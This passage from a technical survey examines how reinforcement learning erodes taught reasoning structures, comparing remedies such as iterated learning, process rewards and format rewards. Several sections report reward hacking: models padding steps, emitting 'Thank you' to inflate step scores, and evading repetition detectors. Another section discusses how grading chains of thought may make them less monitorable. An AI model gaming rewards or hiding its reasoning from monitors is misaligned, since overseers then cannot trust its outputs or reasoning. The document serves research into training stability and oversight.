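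1. Copy the student pair to make the teacher pair.
2. Train the teacher pair on the task reward, for 4,000 updates in the translation relay.
3. Have the teacher's speaker write its most likely message for each of many training inputs.
4. Train the student's speaker to imitate those messages, but only for 200 updates.
5. Freeze the student's speaker and train the student's listener on the task for 300 updates.
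6. Start again from step 1 with the new student.

The idea comes from research on how languages evolve as each generation learns from a limited number of examples and tends to keep whatever is regular enough to generalize. The short imitation phase in step 4 is similarly meant to pass on consistent patterns and drop odd ones. The method is "seeded" because the first student has learned from human language and each later student continues from the one before. Resetting the student to the original model each time made the task score level off early.

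The researchers tested seeded iterated learning on the French–English–German relay, starting with networks that scored 29.4 in English and 15.7 in German. Task training alone raised the German score to 27.1 but lowered the English score to 14.5, whereas seeded iterated learning raised German to 28.3 and kept English at 29.4. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English after imitation than to the teacher's.

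Lu and colleagues also compared seeded iterated learning with adding a supervised loss on the original human translations, at three weights. A weight of 0.1 allowed a large drift in English, to 19.2. A weight of 5 kept English at 30.8 but held German to 24.6. The middle weight largely avoided this trade-off, scoring 29.7 in English and 27.4 in German, although Lu and colleagues describe the trade-off as inherent. The middle weight also did slightly better on meaning than seeded iterated learning. When an image-matching model used the English message to pick the right picture from 20, it succeeded 23.7% of the time with the middle weight and 21.7% with seeded iterated learning. Human readers preferred seeded iterated learning in a little over 60% of direct comparisons, which was not enough to rule out chance. The main advantage of seeded iterated learning may be that it needs no human examples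 after the start.

When seeded iterated learning was stopped partway and ordinary task training continued, the English score immediately began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving. This happened whether the switch came after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates. The long period of stable English did not prevent later drift, which suggests that a remedy has to run for as long as the task reward does.

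The length of each phase also affected the results. In a simpler game with made-up words, imitation kept interrupting progress when the teacher had too little task training, and the student copied a teacher that had already drifted when it had too much. Copying the teacher's full probabilities over a long imitation phase also lowered the language score, as expected if the filter depends on the student learning incompletely.

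However, this method favors regular language whether or not it is meaningful. The student's English became more probable than the original network's, but the picture-matching score did not change. A stock plan repeated for every question would be easy to imitate, so the method would probably pass it on to the student.

### When to use human examples

Most of these methods begin with human examples, but some researchers had let agents invent a language first and planned to steer it towards a human one later. *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) compared the two orders. The researchers tested how well a trained listener understood an expert speaker of the target language in two games. In an artificial game, the listener reconstructed an object from a description of its properties. The other game used photographs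 and English captions.

Starting with supervision worked better in both games. A small version of the artificial game, with ten words for ten values of one property, shows why. The supervised examples covered only four of the words. Agents that learned those four first found sensible meanings for some of the other words when they practised the task. Agents that practised first settled on their own meanings for all ten words, and the later examples corrected only the four they covered. Some words then shared a meaning, so the agents could no longer solve the task with the language.

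In the photograph game, however, one pass of supervised learning followed by one pass of practice did much worse than alternating between the two. The agents' understanding of the human captions usually dropped after each round of practice, then rose to a higher level than before with the next supervised round. Freezing the speaker some of the time helped slightly. Lowe and colleagues caution that the alternating schedules differed little from each other and might rank differently in other settings.

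### One listener for several tasks

A meaning that suits one task may be a nuisance in another. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, used this to stabilize language without adding a language reward. They first analysed a game in which an instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, which pushes a button. The triangle calls for red and the square for blue. Let i be the probability that the instructor sends the correct words, and e the probability that the executor does what the words say. Under gradient training, apart from a constant factor,

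di/dt = e − ½ and de/dt = i − ½.

Adding the two equations shows that i + e moves away from 1 on whichever side it starts. Suppose the executor usually obeys, with e = 0.6, but the instructor usually sends the wrong words, with i = 0.3. The executor gains by doing the opposite of what it reads, and both probabilities fall toward zero. The pair ends up winning every time with the meanings of "red" and "blue" swapped.

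Now add a second task in which the triangle calls for blue, with its own instructor but the same executor. Let i₁ and i₂ be the probabilities that each instructor sends "push red" for a triangle. The second instructor's equation has the opposite sign, and the executor's becomes

de/dt = i₁ − i₂.

If both instructors start at 0.3, training initially doesn't push the executor either way. Because the executor obeys more often than not, i₁ rises and i₂ falls, and obeying then earns more reward than disobeying in both tasks. Jacob and colleagues prove that an executor that starts above one half can't drift in this setting. The proof assumes that the instructors start out identical and that one number describes each agent.

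They then tried the idea in a strategy game, where an instructor picks one of 500 fixed English commands and an executor controls an army. Both first imitated human players, then trained on a reward for winning. Fixed commands rule out structural drift, but their meanings can still change. After training on one set of rules, the executor would sometimes read "swordman" as "spearman". Spearmen were slightly stronger in this game, so misreading the command helped the executor win battles.

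Jacob and colleagues trained another executor on three versions of the rules at once, with a separate instructor for each. To test for drift, they paired each executor with the instructor that had only imitated people. The single-version executor won 48% of these games and the three-version executor won 61%. However, the three-version executor had played three times as many games in total. Giving the single-version executor the same amount of practice raised its win rate to 59%, which closed most of the gap. When these two equally practiced executors were paired with instructors from three other versions of the rules, the three-version executor's win rate was two to four percentage points higher.

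### What the remedies preserved and cost

The table compares task training with and without each remedy. In the translation relays, the language score is the BLEU score of the English and the task score is the BLEU score of the German. In the picture game, the language score is the accuracy of human listeners and the task score is the accuracy of the trained listener. In the strategy game, the language score is the win rate with the instructor that imitated people and the task score is the win rate with the executor's own instructor, for equal total practice. Scores are comparable only within a game.

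| Remedy | Game | Language score, without and with | Task score, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen first translator | Translation, 2019 | 12.4 → 27.2 | 24.5 → 22.4 |
| Language-model reward | Translation, 2019 | 12.4 → 21.6 | 24.5 → 26.9 |
| Language-model and picture rewards | Translation, 2019 | 12.4 → 23.7 | 24.5 → 27.9 |
| KL penalty | Pictures | 62% → 69% | 82% → 79% |
| Multi-task training, equal weights | Pictures | 62% → 69% | 82% → 90% |
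| Frozen captioner, noisy-channel reranker | Pictures | 62% → 86% | 82% → 83% |
| Cap on message length | Translation, 2020 | 14.5 → 23.4 | 27.1 → 26.9 |
| Supervised loss, weight 1 | Translation, 2020 | 14.5 → 29.7 | 27.1 → 27.4 |
| Supervised loss, weight 5 | Translation, 2020 | 14.5 → 30.8 | 27.1 → 24.6 |
| Seeded iterated learning | Translation, 2020 | 14.5 → 29.4 | 27.1 → 28.3 |
| Three versions of the rules | Strategy | 59% → 61% | 87% → 77% |

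All the 2019 translation runs already capped message length, because the first network kept repeating words without a cap. In the 2020 relay, the cap alone recovered more than half of the lost English with almost no downside.

Protecting the language often did not lower the task score, and several remedies raised it. The 2019 relay paper suggests that its constraints narrow the search to a more stable set of possible languages. The starting point may also matter. The relay's networks had learned from talks and then had to translate captions, so they could improve a lot while still using English. A reasoning model that already does well with its approved plan might have less room to improve its score while keeping to that plan.

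### From messages between agents to a chain of thought

In these games, one network writes and another reads, but a reasoning model reads its own chain of thought, so every update changes the writer and the reader together. This makes it most like the jointly trained pairs, which were prone to private meanings, and a developer can't freeze the reader without freezing the writer too. A separate frozen model could read the reasoning and help set the reward, much like the fixed listener in the picture game, but none of these experiments tested that on reasoning.

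It also matters what information the reader has besides the message. In the translation relay, the second network saw only the English message, so better German had to come through that message, even if the English was garbled. A reasoning model still has access to the question when it answers, and it may do some of the reasoning without writing it down. Its written reasoning can therefore become irrelevant to the answer rather than turning into a code. It seems to have become irrelevant on some of the tasks that Yu and colleagues studied. A remedy that keeps messages between agents meaningful might not prevent this.

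The strategy game comes closer, because its executor sees the battlefield and could ignore its commands. Jacob and colleagues tested whether it did by giving the three-version executor random commands in an unfamiliar version of the game. It won 33% of the time, compared with 88% when the commands came from an instructor trained on that version. This is the same kind of test as altering a step in a chain of thought. The game is also the closest of the six to an approved decomposition, since a command such as "build a spearman" should govern the actions under it, much as an item in a plan should govern its step.

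The numbers from these experiments are harder to apply to large language models because the experiments were much smaller. The translation networks had single recurrent layers of 256 units, and the photograph game used a vocabulary of 100 words. Messages were a few dozen words at most, while a chain of thought can run to thousands. Lowe and colleagues note that they did not study agents with large-scale pretraining or tasks that require many successive decisions. A large model starts with much more firmly established language patterns, which should slow drift, but it also has more capacity to hide information in ordinary-looking text.

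The learning signal also differed from GRPO's. Lu and colleagues and Lowe and colleagues sent gradients from the listener back through the words of the message, which gave the speaker detailed information about each word. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. The 2019 relay and the picture game used policy gradients, which are closer to current practice, but none of these studies tested seeded iterated learning with policy gradients.

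The finding that fluency does not protect meaning should still hold despite these differences, because it depends on what the reward measures and not on the size of the network. If a reward checks only the form of a plan, the model can change the plan's content without losing reward. The ranking of the remedies is much less certain. A KL penalty helped in the picture game, but the one Lu and colleagues tried in the translation relay did worse than no remedy on both scores. The picture game's penalty measured distance from the speaker's own starting point, while the relay's measured distance from a general model of captions, so the two results do not test the same remedy.

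## Adding process rewards to the outcome reward

Instead of relying on the outcome reward to preserve the approved structure, developers can reward the structure directly. Let R_out be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let S be a structure score from 0 to 1. The simplest combined reward is

R = R_out + λ · S

where λ (lambda) sets how much full structure is worth compared with a correct answer.

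### How large the weight must be

In the two-class illustration, rollouts succeeded 60% of the time with the numbered plan and 70% without it, and the plan died out. Suppose that every planned rollout now gets S = 1 and every other rollout gets 0. The log-odds of writing a plan then change at the rate

dz/dt = q(1 − q)(0.60 + λ − 0.70) = q(1 − q)(λ − 0.10).

Training preserves the plan only if the process reward's weight, λ, exceeds 0.10, the gap in success rates. Above that value, training drives the share of planned rollouts towards 100%, and below it, towards zero, so no weight holds the share at, say, 80%. At λ = 0.09, the share falls ten times more slowly than with no process reward, so a short run could look stable even though the decline continues.

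A developer can estimate the gap by comparing rollouts with and without a plan for the same prompts, but the estimate becomes outdated as the model learns. The gap also varies by problem type. If planning lowers accuracy by 2 points on easy problems and 15 on hard ones, a weight of 0.10 could preserve the plan on the easy problems but lose it on the hard ones, where readers may need it most.

### Sums, gates, products and filters

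The required weight also depends on how the developer combines the two scores. The table gives the weight at which the plan starts to win in the two-class illustration, for the original success rates and for harder problems with the same gap.

| Combination | Reward | 60% success with plan, 70% without | 10% with plan, 20% without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | R_out + λS | λ above 0.10 | λ above 0.10 |
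| Weighted average | (1 − λ)R_out + λS | λ above 0.09 | λ above 0.09 |
| Gated bonus | R_out + λ · R_out · S | λ above 0.17 | λ above 1.00 |
| Product | R_out · S | plan always wins | plan always wins |

*Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes an earlier method that used the weighted average, with the mean score of the steps as S. Like the sum, this rewards a plan even when the answer is wrong. On problems that the model never solves, rollouts differ in reward only through S, so training on those problems would teach the model to write wrong solutions whose steps score well.

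A gated bonus avoids this by counting S only when the answer is correct. *ReCode* (2025) uses a gate for code generation, on the grounds that a model can raise a learned reasoning score without writing code that passes more tests. But the model must then solve a problem to get the bonus, so the bonus's weight must offset the ratio of the success rates, not just their difference. On hard problems, the bonus may need to be as large as the outcome reward.

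Multiplying the process and outcome rewards protects the plan most strongly, because a correct answer without a plan gets no reward. The drawbacks are that a sound solution without a plan scores the same as a failure, and that if planned rollouts rarely succeed, the model gets few rewards to learn from.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the step scores of wrong answers but subtracts their average from each. A wrong answer with better steps then gets a higher reward than one with worse steps, but the average reward for wrong answers doesn't change.

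All of these give one number to the whole rollout, while step-level methods give different tokens different advantages. For instance, *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds a signal built from step rewards to the usual GRPO advantage. Such methods need not give the opening word "Plan" the full penalty for a later arithmetic error.

Filtering leaves the reward alone and changes which rollouts the model learns from. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, proposed a filter called PROF that works in four steps:

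1. Sample more rollouts than the update will use.
2. Sort them into correct and incorrect answers, and average the step scores of each rollout.
3. Keep the correct rollouts with the highest averages, and either a random selection of the incorrect ones or those with the lowest averages.
4. Choose how many to keep from each side so that the numbers are as equal as possible, then run GRPO with the outcome reward alone.

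A filter applied to plans could reverse the push in the earlier group of eight, where two of the four planned rollouts and three of the four unplanned ones were correct. Suppose the filter keeps the two correct rollouts with plans and a random two of the three wrong ones. Correct rollouts then get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1, so the net push on "Plan" averages +0.67 instead of −1.03. But the filter has no effect if every rollout in a group is correct, because all the rollouts it keeps have the same reward.

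### What group normalization does to the weight

With a sum, GRPO behaves very differently when every answer is correct, because only the process reward then varies within the group. Suppose all eight rollouts reach the right answer and six of them have the plan. With λ = 0.1, the planned rollouts get a reward of 1.1 and the others 1.0. The mean is 1.075 and the standard deviation 0.043, so the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73. With λ = 0.01, the differences and the standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages don't change. They are the same for any positive λ, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to the denominator. GRPO therefore pushes down a correct answer without a plan more strongly than it pushed down a wrong answer in the earlier group, where the advantage was −1.29.

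The weight still matters in groups with both right and wrong answers. In the earlier group, a weight of λ = 0.1 only reduces the net push on "Plan" from −1.03 to −0.63. Making the push positive would take a weight above 0.25, the gap in success rates within that group.

Groups with only correct answers lower the threshold because they reinforce the plan at full strength, however small the weight. In the two-class illustration with groups of eight, the threshold falls from 0.10 to about 0.07. If the success rates rise to 85% and 95%, the gap is still 0.10, but when half the rollouts have plans, 43% of groups are entirely correct, and any positive weight preserves the plan. The same λ has more influence as the model improves, which helps if S is a good measure of structure but does harm if the model has learned to inflate S.

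*GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately within the group and then adds them. If λ multiplies the normalized structure score, the advantages in the all-correct group become +0.06 and −0.17, so the developer can again use λ to control their size. Separate normalization also preserves distinctions that adding the rewards first can erase. With λ = 1, for example, a correct answer without a plan and a wrong answer with one both total 1, and *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that ordinary GRPO cannot distinguish rollouts with equal totals. On a mathematics task, *GDPO* reports that separate normalization eliminated a training collapse that occurred with GRPO. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-supervised Non-verifiable Agentic Tasks* (2025), several other ways of scaling process rewards led to collapse, so the normalization method may matter as much as the weight.

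Scaling S doesn't help once plans disappear from the samples. If none of the eight rollouts has a plan, S adds zero to every reward and doesn't change the advantages. If all eight answers are correct and only one has a plan, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, so plans can recover while they still appear occasionally. It is safer to start the structure reward before plans become rare.

### Where the score comes from

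A program computes a rule-checked score, for example by parsing tags and templates or checking that the text is in a required language. Such scores usually cover only the surface of the text, but rules can check more when the problem comes with a known line of reasoning. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) used an outcome-gated reward for matching a reference trace on synthetic logic problems, and varied the weight of the match from 0 to 1 in two training mixtures. With the outcome reward alone, performance on abductive problems (working back from observations to an explanation) fell below its level before reinforcement learning. A weight of 0.2 was enough to restore it in both mixtures. However, few real problems have a single reference trace, and a model may have good reasons to depart from one.

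A learned score usually comes from a process reward model, which is trained to estimate the probability that each step is correct given the problem and the earlier steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of this probability as one possible reward for the step. The model learns from a fixed set of solutions, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the text it has to score. Ye and colleagues point out that such models often misjudge unfamiliar responses to difficult problems.

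Some learned scores need no labels for individual steps. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) trains a model on whether whole responses are correct, with a reward defined as

r = β · log(π_φ / π_ref)

where π_φ is the probability that the trained scorer gives the text, π_ref is a reference model's probability and β is a scale. Applied to one token at a time, the same formula also gives a score for each token. PRIME, a method from 2025, uses such a scorer during reinforcement learning. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, PRIME keeps only prompts with both right and wrong rollouts, updates the scorer on their outcomes, and then combines its token scores with the outcome reward.

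A scorer of this kind would do little to protect a taught plan that doesn't help. It learns which text predicts a correct answer, so it would probably lower the plan's score wherever rollouts without a plan succeed more often. It may also score individual steps inaccurately, since *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) notes that training fits the score of the complete response, while reinforcement learning uses scores of partial responses.

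A judge-based score comes from a general language model given written instructions. A developer could ask the judge whether step 2 carries out item 2 of the plan, which neither a parser nor an ordinary process reward model checks. This flexibility makes a judge the most natural scorer for approved decompositions, but it costs more to run and its scores can depend on writing style.

### Reasoning errors under outcome and process feedback

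*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics problems. People checked the steps in 200 solutions with correct final answers from each of ten versions of the model. Trace error is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step.

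For reinforcement learning, the researchers used expert iteration, which samples many solutions or steps, keeps the best and trains the model to imitate them. One version kept solutions with correct final answers. Another kept the solutions rated highest by a reward model trained on outcomes. A third built each solution step by step, using a reward model trained on human labels to choose each step from 96 candidates. At test time, the researchers sampled 96 solutions per problem and selected one by majority vote or with a reward model.

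| Training | Selection at test time | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt, then rewards for correct answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Supervised training on worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Supervised training, then rewards for correct answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Supervised training, then rewards for correct answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% |
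| Supervised training, then outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Supervised training, then step-trained reward model | Step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The second and third rows come closest to the case of a taught structure. Training on correct answers after supervised training lowered final-answer error by about 2 points. Trace error rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, but the rise was not statistically significant. The third row's trace error would be 4.6% if both raters had to find a mistake and 19.6% if only one did. Outcome training did much worse when the model had never trained on worked solutions. One of that model's solutions reached the right number of face masks after stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

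The last three rows show that most of the improvement in reasoning steps came from selecting solutions at test time. When a reward model selected the solutions, models that began with supervised training had nearly the same trace error whichever reward they were trained on. The training reward made a clear difference only for models without supervised training, where using an outcome-trained reward model instead of answer correctness as the reward cut trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%.

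That reward model was trained without step labels, yet its predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time and outcome labels, which it was trained on, only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They caution that this may be particular to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers. Expert iteration also differs from GRPO because it only trains the model to imitate selected text, without making failed outputs less likely. A model could also take correct steps that aren't the approved ones, for example by dropping its numbered plan without making a mistake.

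### How models exploit step scores

A model can raise a learned step score without reasoning better. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found that the way training assigns credit to each step matters a lot. The usual method credits a step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Their alternative, PURE, uses the lowest of these rewards and gives no credit to steps after the worst one in the response.

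Suppose the plan model writes a good plan, gets step 1 right and makes a mistake in step 2 that spoils step 3. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Part of the response | Step score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Step 1 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Step 2 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Step 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

Summing the rewards encourages the plan and discourages the steps that carry it out. Cheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in a real response, where credit shifted from the solution to the preliminary thinking. Models trained this way learned to write the thinking without solving the problem. A model taught to decompose problems would likewise write good plans without carrying them out.

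They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 mathematics problems, using a process reward model trained on human step labels. In their reported runs with summed credit, training collapsed at step 25, even when some problems also had an outcome reward. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30%, compared with 39.5% before this training.

The minimum was much more stable, but every run trained on step scores alone eventually failed. In the main example, the step score rose after step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to write irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", or nothing. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it scored the reply highly without accounting for the lack of a solution after it.

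Adding the outcome reward for a random tenth of the problems prevented this. On the larger mathematics model, the mixture averaged 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for the outcome reward alone. A model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% in the same comparison. Of the mixture's 5-point lead over the outcome reward alone, 4.5 points come from a single benchmark, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the gain in stability. On one benchmark, runs with step scores matched the accuracy of the outcome reward in about 30% as many training steps.

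The outcome reward did not prevent every failure. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards in the mixture, training collapsed at training step 365, within five updates of the first long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct. Using a detector to withhold reward from such responses didn't help much, because the model learned forms of repetition that the detector missed.

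Ye and colleagues compared PROF with a reward that blended step scores and outcomes. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was as follows.

| Starting model | Outcome reward only | Blended reward | PROF, random wrong answers | PROF, lowest-scoring wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
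| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The blend did worse than the outcome reward alone in every case. Responses kept getting longer as models padded them with repetitive steps, which raised the average step score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the same problem more generally, as models adding steps that are correct but irrelevant. The blend did worst on Llama, perhaps because the process reward model was trained on text more like Qwen's.

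Filtering avoided the padding but improved the reasoning only modestly. A judge model found flawed reasoning in 8% of the correct answers from the model trained on outcomes alone and in 6% of those from the PROF model. In an earlier check on the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, 26% of correct answers had flawed reasoning. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct answers removed 66% of the flawed ones, while discarding half at random would have removed about 50%.

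Exploiting the process reward can also use up the turns or space that a model needs for its task. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent, which works through a series of tool calls, and added a judge's score for individual turns as a process reward. When this reward had a fixed weight, it kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent ran out of turns or space in 44.1% of rollouts, compared with 0.3% under the outcome reward alone.

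Gradually reducing the weight to zero solved this. The agent then matched outcome-only training on three kinds of task (0.568 against 0.559) and improved more on a fourth (by 0.141 against 0.050). But a developer who wants to keep a structure that lowers the success rate can't safely copy this schedule. Once λ falls below the gap in success rates, the outcome reward starts to remove the plan again, much as English decayed in the translation relay when seeded iterated learning stopped.

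### Consistent reasoning in vision-language models

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tested a reward for one narrow property, whether the answer agrees with the conclusion of the reasoning. Vision-language models (VLMs) answer questions about images. The researchers used GRPO to train one with 7 billion parameters on roughly 47,000 questions about counting and spatial relations, and added about 2,100 geometry problems in some runs. A response got 1 for a correct answer in the required format, 0.1 for the format alone and 0 otherwise. A separate language model judged whether the reasoning and answer agreed. When the researchers checked this judgement with three different models, all three gave the same verdict in 89% to 94% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

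As training went on, accuracy rose while the consistency of the reasoning generally fell. The model increasingly gave correct answers that its reasoning contradicted or did not support. The format reward did not prevent this because it only checked that the reasoning and answer were in the right places. Results varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets, so the general trend is more informative than any single curve.

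The researchers then gave credit for a correct answer only if the judge found it consistent with the reasoning. This reward is close to the product in the earlier table, with consistency as S. Accuracy and consistency no longer diverged, and the share of responses that were both correct and consistent generally rose on ordinary questions.

The consistency reward failed when the researchers combined it with training against misleading text. That training added a caption or an opening line of reasoning to 40% of the counting and spatial questions, and half of these additions were wrong. Without the reward, the model often learned to describe the image again and correct a bad caption, but with it, training became unstable and the model copied the added text. Given a picture of carrot sticks with a caption about celery sticks, the model repeated the caption as its only sentence of reasoning and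 answered "celery sticks".

Zhao and colleagues suggest that training encouraged copying because a helpful caption made it easy to be both correct and consistent. The celery answer agrees with its reasoning, so a consistency score alone would count it as a success. The researchers also stress that agreement is not evidence that the reasoning produced the answer.

### Whether grading teaches presentation

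The general objection to process rewards is that they grade the reasoning a model writes, which may not be what determines its answer. Training can raise the score by improving the reasoning or by making the text look better, and the reward doesn't distinguish between them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. This also matters for safety because developers read chains of thought to find misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading them as potentially far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Chains of thought could become less informative if a model learns to make them presentable.

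The objection is probably weaker for scores that check only format. A rule that only requires a numbered plan can produce boilerplate, but it gives the model little reason to change what it discloses under each number. A judge that rates whether the reasoning seems sound or well intentioned gives the model a reason to change the content itself.

In 2026, OpenAI reported that it had accidentally applied this kind of pressure in parts of the reinforcement learning for several released models, because the language models that graded responses also had access to the chain of thought. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research after OpenAI shared a draft of its report, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the rollouts for one of the models, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic had made a similar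 mistake in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in how well a reader could monitor the models' reasoning. Its main evidence was that seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores graders gave, and that the models' monitorability score, from the evaluations by Guan and colleagues described earlier, stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and again saw no effect on that score.

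Redwood Research largely agreed with OpenAI's conclusion, and estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have added. But the evidence could not rule out subtle effects. The comparison of graders was too imprecise to exclude a change in about 1% of scores, and even weak, rare pressure could act on many rollouts in a very large training run. A model could also stop mentioning some rare but important kind of thought without changing its average monitorability.

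OpenAI ran further experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, and all but one affected more samples than the accidental grading had in any released model. The experiments did not substantially change the properties that the researchers measured. Redwood Research accepts this for those properties but expects others to change at different speeds. It also suggests that supervised training on the outputs of earlier models and rewards for the final output that spill over into the reasoning may matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

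The incident provides little evidence about the effects of deliberately rewarding structure. The scores from OpenAI's graders barely depended on the chain of thought, whereas a structure reward must depend on the reasoning to work and would usually apply to every rollout. A developer who uses one therefore needs to test whether answers still depend on the reasoning steps, using a measure that is not part of the reward.

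## Format rewards and output templates

A format reward goes to any response that has the required tags, sections or headings in the required order, whatever the model writes inside them. It is the easiest structure score to compute, because a short program can check every rollout without human labels or a judge model.

### A template, a parser and a score

A format reward starts with a template, an instruction in the prompt that describes the form of the response. A well-known example is the template for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model (a model that has only learned to continue text). In this template, the model is instructed to put its reasoning in one pair of tags and then its answer in another. A parser checks whether the response has this form, and a scoring rule turns the result into a reward.

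The parser rule sketched earlier for the numbered plan can be made exact with three checks:

1. The first line opens with "Plan:" and lists at least two items, numbered from (1) without gaps.
2. The next lines contain exactly one numbered step for each item, in the same order.
3. The last line is "Answer:" followed by a number.

The full solution to the pens problem passes all three. Suppose that the model instead merges the last two steps:

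> Plan: (1) find the cost of the pens; (2) find the cost of the notebooks; (3) subtract both from 30.
>
> 1. Four pens cost 4 × 3 = 12.
> 2. Two notebooks cost 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves 30 − 12 − 10 = 8.
>
> Answer: 8

Or it writes a plan with nothing in it:

> Plan: (1) understand the problem; (2) solve it.
>
> 1. I have understood the problem.
> 2. I have solved it.
>
> Answer: 8

A pass score is 1 if every check succeeds and 0 otherwise, as in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025). A graded score gives partial credit, such as the share of checks passed. A gate allows the outcome reward only if the response passes.

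| Response (all with the right answer) | Pass score | Graded score | Outcome reward after a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan and steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Last two steps merged | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Empty plan | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three rules rank the empty plan above the useful one with a merged step, and none separates it from the full solution.

Some outcome rewards enforce a format without a separate format reward. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), the answer checker reads only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer anywhere else scores zero. The base model learned the format early in training from this reward alone. But such a checker protects only the parts of the output it needs to find the answer, so it would preserve the plan model's answer line without protecting the plan.

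### What the rule can hold in place

A parser can enforce tags, their order, the number of sections, and simple links between sections, such as one step per planned item. It can't establish that a section does what its label describes. A stricter rule could require an equation in every step, but an irrelevant equation such as "1 + 1 = 2" would satisfy it.

Checking content requires more information about the problem than checking format. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, combines an all-or-nothing format reward with rewards for identifying the chart's type, reconstructing its data table, and reasoning in a way that stays close to reference explanations. Responses with empty sections earn less under this scheme, but each training example must include a known chart type, table and explanation.

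*VeriLogic* (2026) prescribes three reasoning paths for logic problems and computes a separate advantage for each. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 93.67% on 1,700 questions, compared with 92.70% when one reward covered the whole response. This one-point gap could be noise, and a control run with random rewards reached 91.94%. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning, when translating the problems into formal logic raised accuracy from 80.70% to 90.00%.

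A format reward also does not determine how informative the reasoning is. In their study of monitorability during GRPO, Xiong and colleagues rewarded only correct answers and correct format. Over the first 300 steps, g-mean² rose by 0.17 with instruction-following tasks, 0.11 with mathematics problems and 0.06 with science problems. Training on mathematics from step 300 to step 800 brought no further gain. Every run included the format reward, so its own contribution is unknown, but the training data clearly mattered under the same kind of reward.

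### Early saturation

Models learn a format much faster than they learn to solve harder problems. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, once with a reward for correct answers and once with a reward for format alone. The format reward checked how the model presented its mathematics, including whether software could parse the answer as a mathematical expression. The two runs improved equally for about the first 15 steps, which accounted for about 85% of the total gain. The format-only run then stayed almost flat past step 100.

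Training with the format reward raised the final average on three benchmarks from 36.6% to 51.6%, while the correctness reward reached 53.0%. On other models, the format reward produced a smaller share of the correctness reward's gain, 58% on a Llama model and 44% on a Mistral model. Some of the accuracy that reinforcement learning adds to a base model therefore comes from presenting answers properly, which a developer could mistake for better reasoning.

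The format reward saturates because GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. When every rollout passes the parser, the format reward adds the same amount to each and cancels out. If 5% of rollouts break the format, about 34% of groups of eight contain a violation, compared with only 8% of groups if the rate is 1%. Rare violations are still penalized strongly when they occur. If all eight answers in a group are correct but one breaks the format, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38.

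A model that has learned to write plans from supervised examples may already pass the format check on nearly every rollout when reinforcement learning begins. The format reward then mainly keeps the model from losing the format, so a flat reward curve is no reason to remove it. But a saturated format reward does not encourage better plans. If the model gradually replaces full plans with empty ones, every rollout still passes and the curve stays flat.

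### Training with and without a format reward

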